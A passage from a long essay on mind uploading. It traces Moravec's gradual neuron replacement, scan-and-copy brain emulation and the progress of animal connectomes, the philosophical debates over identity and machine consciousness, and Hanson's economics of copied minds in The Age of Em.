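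In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec described mind transfer as the result of a series of medical treatments. People first wear harnesses that let them see, hear and feel through distant robots. As their bodies weaken, they connect their nerves directly to the electronics, until each person is a brain kept alive in a vat. When the brain begins to fail, they gradually replace the failing parts with electronic equivalents. Each step treats a disability, so nobody has to choose a single momentous operation. But a part that has already failed is a poor model for its replacement. Doctors would have to record it while it was healthy, or fit a standard part and lose whatever the old one had stored.

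Moravec added that a human mind without senses soon breaks down, and that people in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after twelve hours. A transferred mind would therefore need a robot body or a convincing simulation of one. Sandberg and Bostrom agree, and their plan includes simulations of a body and its surroundings.

### Why later plans start with a dead brain

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, set out the main alternative in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989). A laboratory would slice a brain into very thin sections, stain them, photograph them with an electron microscope and use computers to trace each cell from one picture to the next. Biologists had already mapped the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm this way, tracing the cells by eye. Merkle thought automation would make it possible to map all the human brain's connections in "only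 a few decades".

Merkle knew that a wiring diagram was not enough, but he gave reasons to hope that dead tissue shows much about how it worked. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, come in two types that look different under the microscope, and in every case studied, one type excited the next cell and the other inhibited it. In sea snails, synapses looked different after training. Chemical stains could also mark the molecules that make a stretch of membrane fire.

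Hanson took up this method in his 1994 article on uploads. He imagined taking a brain apart, identifying each small unit, its internal state and its connections, and modelling the whole on a computer, even if this destroyed the original. He compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. He thought a good enough model of each unit must exist, because ordinary physics is local and brains withstand small disturbances. He also expected some attempts to fail. For example, a copy that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

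Hanson cites Merkle for the feasibility of the method, which shows Merkle's influence on this point. Hanson also thanks Moravec for comments, but nothing in the article resembles the robot surgeon, which suggests that Moravec's operation had little influence here.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, which Hanson and Merkle attended. Under the plan, a laboratory scans a preserved brain, software translates the images into a model of its cells and connections, and a computer runs the model. In an informal poll, participants mostly favoured modelling the brain at a level of detail between individual firing neurons and the chemistry inside them. They agreed that the scan should record points 5 nanometres apart within each slice and 50 nanometres apart between slices.

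At that resolution, a human brain comes to about 10²¹ points. An electron microscope of 2008 recorded a million points a second, so a single instrument would have needed more than 30 million years. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each, recording only a tenth of the brain in full detail, which would take less than four years. Another 1,000 machines would need about three and a half years to slice the brain. The project would be huge, but it would mostly require more and faster copies of machines that already existed, whereas nothing like Moravec's hand existed.

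A dead brain has other practical advantages. Technicians can freeze or harden it, stain it with heavy metals, expose it to beams that would kill living cells, and photograph a slice again if they need to. They can take years to build the model, run it slowly at first, and correct it before anyone depends on it. Moravec's surgeon, by contrast, has to scan a living, changing organ, connect to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre, and keep the patient conscious throughout.

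Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that gradual replacement is unlikely to come first, since any technology able to do it could also take a brain apart and scan the pieces. Their argument about the order of events is convincing, but it does not show that patients would want to be scanned and copied. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that people who fear losing consciousness might prefer gradual replacement.

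Scan-and-copy loses whatever the brain held only as electrical activity. The copy would probably not remember the time just before the scan, though people have recovered after extreme cold stopped their brain activity. Scanning only the brain would also lose what the spinal cord had learned, and a copy attached to a standard cord might spend what felt to it like months learning to move. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation will probably need the cord too, which would add very little to the scanning. The most serious risk is that no convenient level of detail exists for simulating a brain. If the behaviour of a whole brain depends on events among single molecules, a model of cells and synapses will never emulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that only building and testing small models could settle this question.

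### Maps and models of animal brains

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is the most recent survey of this work. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, their online summary, compare progress in five species:

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Most complete map | Recording or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 | About ten maps of the nervous system | Half the neurons recorded; models with a simulated body reproduce basic behaviour |
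| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 | Whole brains imaged, tracing still being checked | About 80% of the brain recorded |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | Complete maps of both sexes | Whole-brain models predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons of the cortex recorded |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Trial runs at near-human scale with simplified neurons |

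Tracing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm map, published in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Most of the money goes to people who correct the computer's tracing mistakes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, while correcting the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 a neuron.

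At $100 a neuron, a map of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks. The cost per neuron has fallen by a factor of 165 since the worm was mapped, and it would have to fall by a further factor of 8,600 to bring the total down to $1 billion. There is some hope of this because software is taking over the correcting, and recent methods have cut the software's error rate about tenfold.

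Mapping neurons has advanced much faster than recording their activity. Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, even in the worm. The most common recording method makes active neurons glow and takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to catch individual pulses. Researchers seldom have a map and a recording from the same animal, so they often guess from a neuron's shape how it behaved. Most models leave out neuromodulators.

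The survey's remedy is to record an animal's brain activity while it is alive and then slice and map the same brain. This separates recording from mapping, which Moravec assigned to a single robotic hand. It keeps his idea of checking a model against living tissue, but doesn't require replacing the tissue while it is still working.

The fruit fly shows what can be done with a wiring diagram of a brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces the complete map of a male fly's brain. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, presented a model of 139,255 fly neurons and about 50 million synapses that controls a simulated body. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that its behaviour is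 91 per cent accurate. Matching a fly's behaviour is a weaker test of the model than matching how its neurons fire, because some of the realism can come from the simulated body.

Like the patient with the faulty layer, Eon's fly reacts in ways that look right from moment to moment, but it cannot form memories because nothing it experiences changes its connections. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a stricter test for an emulated insect or snail. Researchers would train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the copy remembered the training. A model that passed would show that a scan can capture what a particular animal has learned, which is a minimum requirement for mind transfer.

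Earlier projects are a reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. It produced useful tools and data, but the leader of the 2025 survey writes on the State of Brain Emulation 2025 website that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade, had related goals. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported a new plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, along with doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model could predict brain activity without copying anyone's wiring, so it would not by itself bring mind transfer much closer.

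The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away". Merkle made a similar forecast in 1989, but only for mapping the brain. The worm *C. elegans* is a better guide to what remains to be done, because the wiring diagram of its 300 neurons is forty years old and models still reproduce only some of its behaviour.

### Implants as partial replacements

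Neural implants are the closest existing technology to the bit-by-bit replacement that Moravec imagined in 1992. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve through about two dozen electrodes, doing the work of damaged cells in the inner ear. Other implants read signals from the brains of paralysed people and let them move a cursor or a robot arm. These devices replace a connection between the brain and the world, but they don't replace the brain's memory or reasoning.

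Researchers at Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California came closer to replacing a function inside the brain. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. A computer model learned to predict the firing of one group of hippocampal neurons from the firing of another. When the electrodes delivered the predicted pattern to the tissue, the patients remembered pictures better. The model covered only a small sample of cells, and the tissue stayed in place and kept working. This was an early, crude form of Moravec's push-button stage, in which a program's output briefly replaces the brain's own signals.

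## Whether the person survives the transfer

Moravec wanted a process that would give people every advantage of the machines "without loss of personal identity". In his story, a patient opens the eyes of a new body. This assumes both that the machine has experiences and that it is the person who lay on the operating table. The philosopher David Chalmers showed that these are separate questions in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an extract from a longer 2010 paper. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would be as conscious as you are and have the same kind of experiences, but anyone who killed you and spared the twin would still have killed you. So even a proof that the machine was conscious would not show that the patient had survived.

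### Pattern identity and body identity

Moravec argued in *Mind Children*, and again in the essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*, that the patient survives. The essay begins with the objection that a copy is only a deluded impostor and that destroying the original kills somebody. Moravec traces this objection to body identity, the view that a person is the stuff of one particular body. He holds instead a view he calls pattern identity, that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever machinery supports them. On this view the rest is "mere jelly", and the person continues if the process does.

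Moravec's test case is the matter transmitter of science fiction. The machine scans a traveller atom by atom, takes the body apart and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. The machine kills the traveller if body identity is right, but transports them if pattern identity is right. With two receivers there would be two people, and Moravec holds that both would be the traveller. He compares a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which is one message however many books it appears in. The message survives until every copy is gone and everyone has forgotten it.

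Moravec holds that two copies are one person at the moment of copying and become two people as their experiences diverge. He admits that saying when this happens is about as hard as saying when a fetus becomes a person. In his view, killing one copy right after copying destroys nobody, killing it after a year is murder, and in between the loss grows with time. He therefore thinks a recent backup should comfort someone in danger, and he attributes any remaining terror to evolution, which shaped our instincts when each of us had only one copy.

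Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. The leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing instead. Moravec's comparison with a sentence implies the abstract view, and he took the idea further. He suggested that if a book described a person completely, a big computer could read it and work out that person's future life. He then wondered whether the experiences might exist in the description even if nobody read it, but did not pursue the question.

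Moravec could have stopped earlier by relying on the word "process" in his definition, since nothing happens in a closed book. But a process happens in a particular place, so processes in two machines seem to be two things from the start. The two parts of his definition, pattern and process, therefore lead to different conclusions about copies.

Moravec also argued against a weak version of the bodily view, one that ties a person to particular atoms. Bodies replace their matter all the time, so this view would imply that we all die continually. Chalmers suspects that nobody holds it. The serious version is that a person survives only if the brain or the living organism does, and an organism, such as a tree, can exchange its atoms and remain the same organism.

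Philosophers have not settled whether the person survives. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological theory of identity, based on continuity of memory and other mental states, and 17 per cent towards a biological one. When asked about a transmitter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. Most supporters of the psychological theory chose survival, while 70 per cent of those who held the biological theory chose death.

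### If the surgeon keeps the old brain

The problem is harder to avoid if the surgeon in the clump-by-clump version removes nothing, so that every clump stays in place, alive and receiving its usual signals. When the last program is running, the surgeon copies the whole set of programs into a robot body and switches all the relays back, and the old brain works as it did before. Two people now remember lying down for the operation and pressing the button, and both want to return to the same home.

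Chalmers turns a case of this kind into an argument against uploading. He calls the one with the old brain BioDave and the upload DigiDave. BioDave naturally seems to be Dave, with Dave's rights to his possessions and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the old brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. On this argument, Dave also dies in an ordinary destructive upload.

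One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being most closely continues them. Once the old brain is gone, that being is DigiDave. But then whether the computer is Dave depends on what the surgeon does with the old brain, even though that changes nothing in the computer.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who counts only biological survival as survival, recalls putting a similar case to Hanson in Bet On It's *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*. Caplan asked whether Hanson would still be alive if somebody uploaded him and then blew his biological head off with a shotgun. Hanson replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller," and added that it all depends on what you choose to define as you. Caplan then asked why anyone should pay to have their head frozen in the hope of a later upload, when they could identify with their Y-chromosome or their writings and live on for free. Hanson answered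 that there are limits to what people can identify with.

Hanson gave a fuller reply in *Philosophy Kills*, on Overcoming Bias. He argued that a mind notices the signals that pass between its cells but not the parts that carry them, which our bodies constantly replace. If somebody moved your information into two new sets of parts, each would feel like you as much as you now feel like the person you were yesterday. Caplan could accept all of this and still disagree, because a copy that was wrong about its own past would feel exactly the same.

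The point about swapped parts is harder for Caplan to answer, because he has to explain why replacing a brain's matter through food is harmless but replacing it with silicon is fatal. A defender of the biological view can say that the organism maintains itself in the first case and dies in the second, but this will persuade only people who already think that a person's survival depends on the organism.

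A commentator quoted in First Things' *The Elephant in the Room* (2009) thought the exchange exposed a common mistake, the belief that there is a deep yes-or-no fact about whether a person has survived. This criticism draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined surgeons dividing a patient's brain and putting each half into a different body, where it works well. The patient cannot be identical to both resulting people, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, we would say the patient had survived, and it is odd to count a double success as a death. Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological continuity matters rather than identity, and that a person can be psychologically continuous with two successors at once.

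On this view Dave has what matters in survival twice over, and he would lose little if the old brain were destroyed at once. Chalmers considers this the best reply open to someone who believes in uploading, though it would leave two people with a legal claim to the same house. Moravec wanted to say that both copies are the traveller, but that cannot be true of two people who go on to lead different lives. Parfit's view supports the same practical advice without the contradiction. Moravec's essay does not mention Parfit, whereas Chalmers says that Parfit strongly influenced his own discussion.

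Parfit's answer may be a bigger problem for Moravec than the contradiction was. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) argues that people who hope to become posthuman need two incompatible views. They have to treat a person as a pattern to believe that uploading works, but the usual reason for wanting it depends on a deeper kind of identity that the pattern view denies, because Parfit argued that one's own survival matters only if that deeper kind exists. Moravec's patient hoped to explore the universe in person for eons, but Moravec expected transferred minds to trade memories until the idea of "you" became fuzzy, which is less than the patient had asked for. People can still want their memories and projects to continue, but that desire is weaker than the desire not to die.

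### What staying awake adds

Moravec's patient stays awake throughout the transfer, which Chalmers thinks strongly supports the view that the patient survives. In Chalmers's example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for a hundred months. No single month's replacement seems enough to end one person and begin another, and if Dave survives every step, he survives the whole process. If he instead gradually ceases to exist, the normal replacement of matter in our brains may be killing us too. Chalmers adds that if each replacement leaves the stream of consciousness unbroken, a single stream runs through the whole process, which is a very strong reason to say that the same person survives it.

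Chalmers then speeds the operation up from months to hours, minutes and seconds. Eventually the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, and it is not obvious why this version should be fatal when the slower ones were not. An opponent can answer that the half-replaced brains help preserve identity. Replacing a ship's planks one by one leaves the same ship, while building a replica from new planks arguably produces a second ship. Chalmers is unsure who is right. He would happily undergo a gradual upload but would hesitate before a sudden destructive one.

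In the case with two claimants, continuity does not determine which one is the survivor. The robot can truthfully report an unbroken train of thought, but so can the patient with the old brain, since the clumps kept receiving the same signals throughout. Continuity does remove the gap in which one person might have stopped and another started, but it is doubtful that such gaps are fatal anyway. Hanson points out that if someone stopped all the signalling in a brain and later restarted it, the person would wake up and carry on.

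Moravec did not think the patient needed to stay awake. He wrote in *After Life* that less gradual methods were conceivable, and his essay included the single-pass scan. If a person is a pattern, only the accuracy of the copy matters. The slow operation is there largely to persuade readers. Once they accept it, they have agreed that a mind can leave its brain, and Moravec then asks them to give up their attachment to one body.

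Moravec also needed the quick methods because most of the benefits he promised depend on them. Backups, travel by laser beam and spare copies all involve building a person from a record. A patient who believed that survival requires unbroken experience would get a faster mind in a better body, but would have no reason to think restoring a backup would bring them back.

Moravec extended pattern identity to the dead, suggesting in *Mind Children* that future computers could work out the past in full detail and bring back everyone who had ever lived. Chalmers leaves open a more modest version, in which a superintelligent machine rebuilds someone from brain scans, recordings and writings. If the result is accurate enough, he says, an optimist will compare it to waking from a long coma. The difficulty with Moravec's version is mostly physical, since nobody could measure the present state of the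 world precisely enough to calculate its past.

### Whether the machine would be conscious

The standard argument that an accurate copy would be conscious also uses gradual replacement. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives it its best-known form. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of your brain, with a chip doing the job of each neuron, has no experiences.
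2. Replace your own neurons with such chips one at a time. This gives a series of brains that runs from you to the duplicate.
3. Each chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so everyone in the series behaves as you do and says the same things about their experiences.
4. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish all at once or fade.
5. If it vanishes all at once, a single neuron makes the difference between a full inner life and none, which would be a break in nature unlike any that physicists have found.
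6. If it fades, some people in the series are conscious, rational and attentive but badly wrong about their own experience.
7. Neither outcome is believable, so the duplicate has experiences after all.

Joe is Chalmers's example of someone whose experience is fading. At a basketball game, he exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms, though he sees only tepid pink. He complains about the noise, which he hears as a distant rumble. People do make large mistakes about their own experience, as when some blind patients insist that they can see. Unlike Joe, though, these patients have damaged reasoning.

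A second argument aims to show that the duplicate's experiences would be the same as yours. If it saw blue where you see red, then somewhere in the series there would have to be two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon circuit that makes the difference in your head as a backup, with a switch. Each time you flipped the switch, your experience of an apple on your desk would change from red to blue or back. But the rest of your brain would receive the same signals either way, so you would notice nothing. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that someone could miss such a change while paying full attention.

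The switch closely resembles Moravec's push-button, but there is no sign that Chalmers took it from him. Chalmers names four other writers on neural replacement, and the earliest work he lists is from 1980.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle imagined the same operation and described three ways it might end. The chips may preserve the patient's mental life completely. Or experience may shrink while the body carries on as normal, so that a patient shown a red object tries to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice calmly report something red. Or the mind may stay intact while the patient loses control of the body and ends up paralysed. Searle took these cases to show that behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mind.

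Chalmers answers both of the bad outcomes. In Searle's story, the patient who is going blind has new thoughts, including horror at what is happening. Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and nothing else in the head could be having those thoughts. This is a good reply to Searle's story, but it does not apply to a patient like Joe, whose experience fades without his realizing it. Chalmers's answer to the second outcome is that paralysis shows the chips have failed to copy the brain's organization, so it is irrelevant to a principle about perfect copies, though it would matter a great deal to the patient.

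In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle allows that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible. But he rejects the inference from the same organization to the same experience. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that specific processes in the brain cause consciousness, and that any other system would need the power to do the same. He would therefore put little trust in the patient's button. He would want neuroscientists to find out which processes produce consciousness in people, by checking that it disappears when they remove those processes and returns when they restore them. They could then look for the same causes elsewhere. Nobody has a theory of these causes yet, and it is unclear how anyone would apply one to a machine that produced consciousness by different means.

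Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, raised two objections in his 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. The first is that the patient's awareness might fade away without the patient noticing. Many parts of the brain work so subtly that the patient might not notice the removal of a small piece, and would have less and less mind left to notice with as the surgeon went on. Penrose is rejecting the claim that a conscious person would know if their experience faded.

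His second objection is that an accurate program cannot exist. He believes that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he expects to find them in an area of physics where present theory has an important gap (Penrose 1990). If he is right, the replacement argument fails at its first step, because no computer chip could do a neuron's job. During the operation, the surgeon's comparison of signals might then show errors that no amount of tuning would remove. Under the first objection, awareness could fade while the signals still matched, and the comparison would not detect the loss.

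Penrose had argued that for any error-free program that certifies proofs, there is a statement that people can see to be true but the program cannot certify. Moravec (1995) replied in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* with a comic dialogue in which a robot presents Penrose with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence", which a robot can safely accept but Penrose cannot. Moravec fairly points out that the trick works against people too, but this concerns mathematical ability and has no bearing on whether the robot feels anything. Penrose also predicted that computers would never achieve genuine insight or intelligence. Computers' recent mathematical proofs make the part about intelligence hard to defend, but whether computers can have experiences is as unsettled as before.

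The most vulnerable part of the replacement argument is the claim that a rational person would notice a change in experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks it not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change when the signals reaching the front of the brain stay the same. Relying on Joe is also somewhat odd, because the sceptic already distrusts the duplicate when it says that it sees red, and Joe's circuits likewise produce those words whatever he experiences. Chalmers has to explain why Joe's report should count for more than the duplicate's.

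Moravec's push-button test has the same weakness. The patient "should experience no difference", and if the program is accurate, the patient will report none, whether or not anything has changed. Chalmers acknowledges this problem with his own switch and sees no point in performing the experiment, because everyone knows what the subject will say.

Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers other replies, including that consciousness has vague boundaries. It might then be indeterminate at some stages of the series whether anybody is conscious, so experience could end without a sudden break and without anyone being definitely conscious and definitely mistaken. Mogensen also points out that Chalmers's conclusion covers only systems that share the brain's organization in fine detail, which the laws of nature may allow only neurons and similar cells to achieve. The argument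 therefore supports a careful emulation much more than the mimic that learns a person's habits from outside.

The argument still has some force. Its opponents have to accept one of three uncomfortable claims: that people can be thoroughly wrong about their own experience, that consciousness can be indeterminate, or that no chip could do a neuron's job. Chalmers expects that in practice people would stop worrying about the issue once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behaved as they always had. He is probably right about what people would come to believe, but their friends would behave the same way even if their experience had faded.

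### How emulation economics handled the question

Hanson's forecasts depend only on how an upload behaves. In his 1994 article, he concedes that some people will doubt that an upload feels anything. But it "must act just as if it feels", because it must act like the original brain, so many people will believe that it does. He then moves on to wages. He likewise treats identity as a problem for law and custom, because people will have to decide which copies get Christmas cards and which ones to punish for a crime that one of them committed. In *The Age of Em* he leaves "Is it conscious?" and "Is it me?" to other writers and asks what sort of society ems would form.

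Caplan objected in 2016 that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy. In his review on Econlib, he argues that the whole book assumes ems are as human as we are. Hanson calls them our "descendants", a word Caplan would reserve for biological humans, as he believes almost everyone else would. Caplan thinks a truly neutral author would have given about half the book to those humans. In a shorter assessment, also on Econlib, he puts their actual share at about 2 per cent and asks why mere simulations would be conscious at all.

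The objection weakens Hanson's predictions less than his descriptions. An employer who can rent an em for less than a person's wage will do so whether or not the em is conscious, and the effect on wages is the same. But whether the result is good depends almost entirely on whether ems are conscious. Caplan says the scenario is a bright one if they feel nothing, since biological humans grow very rich, but it contains a vast number of hard lives if they are conscious.

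Hanson told Caplan in 2009 that a head contains nothing except parts and their signals, and that our own feelings show only that such things can feel. *The Age of Em* relies on this view without arguing for it.

Beliefs about identity affect the forecast only through the supply of volunteers. Anyone who thinks a destructive scan is death will refuse it at any wage. Hanson assumes only that some people would agree to be scanned. Since a computer can copy one willing worker any number of times, a small minority who shared Moravec's view of identity could supply most of the labour, even if that view were false.

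## From copying a mind to a labour market of copies

Moravec and Hanson both expected that any mind running on a computer could be copied. Moravec wrote about how copying would benefit the person, who would have more experiences and be less likely to die. Hanson asked how it would affect wages, and concluded that copies of one willing worker could fill much of a profession.

### What a transferred mind can do

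In Moravec's *After Life*, the patient's new computer has a control labelled "speed", which the surgeon keeps on "slow" during the operation so that the programs stay in step with living tissue. Afterwards, the patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. A glass takes about four tenths of a second to fall from a table. At the new speed, that feels like six or seven minutes, which is long enough to decide whether to catch it.

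Because the mind is now a program, a second machine can run another copy of it. The patient can also store a backup. If an accident destroys the machine, a blank computer can load the backup, and the patient loses only the experiences since the last recording. Moravec thought permanent death very unlikely for a patient with enough backups in different places.

The patient can also travel between planets as a signal on a laser beam. Moravec's most extravagant example is a trip to a neutron star. Nuclear reactions are about a million times faster than chemical ones, so a robot made of neutron-star matter might think a million times faster. The traveller could experience a year there in about half a minute and beam the memories home. Moravec estimates an absence of perhaps a minute, but this leaves out the journey, and the known neutron stars are hundreds of light years away.

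A faster mind would soon need other changes. At a thousand times normal speed, a month would feel like 83 years, and boredom might incapacitate the patient. Moravec thought boredom serves to stop people from wasting time, and he expected the patient to edit the program so that it set in later. The patient would then need more short-term memory to follow longer trains of thought, and more long-term memory to hold the extra decades of experience.

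Finally, Moravec thought minds could merge. Two copies of a person could pool their memories, each labelled with the body it came from. Different people could do the same, or pass on only a single skill. He expected the temptation to swap to be overwhelming, because nobody could carry all of civilization's knowledge and somebody else would usually have a better version of any given skill. In the long run, people would remember mostly other people's experiences, and individuals would become temporary combinations of fragments of minds. He also wanted to include the minds of dolphins, elephants and whales.

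The article does not discuss what a copy would cost, or who would pay for the machine it runs on.

### The contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson gave uploads most of the same abilities and asked what each would do to prices. An investment that pays 5 per cent a year pays a mind running a thousand times faster only 0.005 per cent per subjective year, so fast uploads have little reason to save unless interest rates rise. Backups protect the money spent on training, because an employer can return to an earlier copy if a worker goes stale after some centuries of experience. Moravec presented travelling as a signal as a freedom, but Hanson expected uploads to be wary of it without strong encryption, since an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves.

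Copying has the largest effect. Income per head has risen for the last few centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories built brains for them, and a copy of a trained adult could start work at once. Hanson explained the consequence with the example of a contract lawyer:

1. An upload who practises contract law gets an offer from somebody who will pay to make a copy of her. She doesn't mind either way whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch.
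2. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. For her, this means that its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.
3. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy needs no money to start with. It can borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.
4. Each new copy competes for the same work, so the wage falls. Uploads who still find the bargain acceptable make more copies, until the wage is close to the lowest that any of them will take.
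5. Lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, although the total number of lawyers has risen. Many of those still working are copies of one upload.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an artificial brain costs $5,000 a year to run and pay off. Ann and Beth are equally good lawyers, but Ann would accept a copy's life on $8,000 a year and Beth on $6,000. Both make copies as the wage falls towards $8,000. Below that, only Beth does, and her copies take over the trade. Hanson thought investors would speed up this selection by seeking out people like Beth, who are the most likely to repay a loan.

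Most people could refuse to be copied without changing the result. But the argument does need several willing uploads, enough that they cannot agree to keep their wages up. An upload with a rare skill and no close rival could limit the number of her copies, much as a software company limits sales by setting a high price. Hanson expected some families of copies to make such decisions centrally.

Hanson also expected uploads to take over some trades sooner than others. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers'. A million copies of one person might also be short of new ideas, which would handicap them in creative work. In contract law their sameness could help, because a client who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the rest.

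### Whether total wealth rises

Hanson claimed that wages would fall but total wealth would rise, so the change could leave almost everyone better off. Whether total pay rises depends on how many more hours employers buy when labour gets cheaper. If halving the wage makes them buy four times as many hours (a constant elasticity of −2), total pay doubles. If they buy only 1.4 times as many (an elasticity of −0.5), total pay falls by about 30%.

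The table shows what happens in each case if uploads drive the wage down to a tenth of its old level. The first row is a multiple of the old hours, and the other rows are multiples of the old total pay. The example assumes that a copy's wage just covers the cost of its hardware, and that the supply of land, machines and everything else stays the same.

| | Power of −2 | Power of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
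| Hours worked | 100 | 3.2 |
| Total pay | 10 | 0.32 |
| Loss to the original workers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain to the owners of everything else | 9 | 1.37 |
| Net gain to original workers and owners | 8.1 | 0.47 |

Total pay rises tenfold in the first case and falls to about a third in the second. Hanson's claim that everyone could come out ahead holds in both, because the owners gain more than the original workers lose. The original workers still lose nine tenths of their pay either way, since the extra pay in the first case goes to the copies and from them to whoever supplies their hardware. A tax that fully compensated the original workers would take a tenth of the owners' gain in the first case and about two thirds in the second, so Hanson's claim is much easier to act on if employers respond strongly to cheap labour.

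Hanson wrote that nobody would be compensated automatically. People who live mainly on wages would do well only if they also owned a share of everything else, including the firms that lend to uploads, and if uploads spent much of their wages repaying those loans. He advised readers to diversify, perhaps by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. If voters demanded more, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them, though he noted that this would move money from the poor to the relatively rich if one counted each copy separately.

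### The economy of *The Age of Em*

Twenty-two years later, Hanson (2016) quantified the argument in *The Age of Em*. He supposes that laboratories have scanned a thousand people whose ems compete for jobs, and that engineers have found a thousand useful small adjustments to their minds. By then, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. He also expects wages to make up a larger share of world income than they do now.

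Most of those wages would go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Hanson expects the originals to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. A clan would share the cost of training, because one member could learn a job and then be copied any number of times. It would also borrow money, sign contracts and take part in politics as a unit.

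Ems would give much of the work to "spurs", copies they make at the start of the day that end or retire when their task is done. Hanson estimates that a spur costs a half or a third as much as an ordinary worker, but the em who made it doesn't keep what it learns. He thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something like forgetting part of a day. In 1994 he compared it to being too drunk to remember a party, and expected people who thought this way to outnumber those who feared it as death.

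In Hanson's scenario, ems also pay for speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so an old em who can no longer compete for work can retire by slowing down. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex gives an example. Suppose a year at normal speed costs $100 and a retired em has $10. At a thousandth of normal speed, a year costs ten cents, which is what $10 earns in a year at 1 per cent interest. The em can live on the interest indefinitely, though it experiences only one week every nineteen years and could lose everything in a war or a crash that it barely has time to notice.

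Hanson's boldest forecast is that the em economy will double every few weeks, compared with about every fifteen years for the world economy now. For the rest of the book he assumes a doubling time of one month. An economy that doubled monthly would be 4,096 times larger after a year, so he expects the era to last only a year or two. To ems who think a thousand times faster than people, this would seem like one or two thousand years.

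Hanson has two arguments for this rate. One is that factories today take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain. Economies can't grow that fast now because people take decades to raise and train, but factories could make ems as quickly as they make anything else. The other is historical. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of about the same size would give a doubling time of a week to a month.

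### Objections and replies

Caplan finds the growth rate the hardest part of the book to believe. In his Econlib review he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow an em economy, including zoning rules, scarce natural resources and any essential task that ems do badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. The historical argument does little to answer him, because it extrapolates from only two earlier jumps. The factory argument is better, but it covers only manufactured goods and does not show how fast anyone could open mines or get permission to build.

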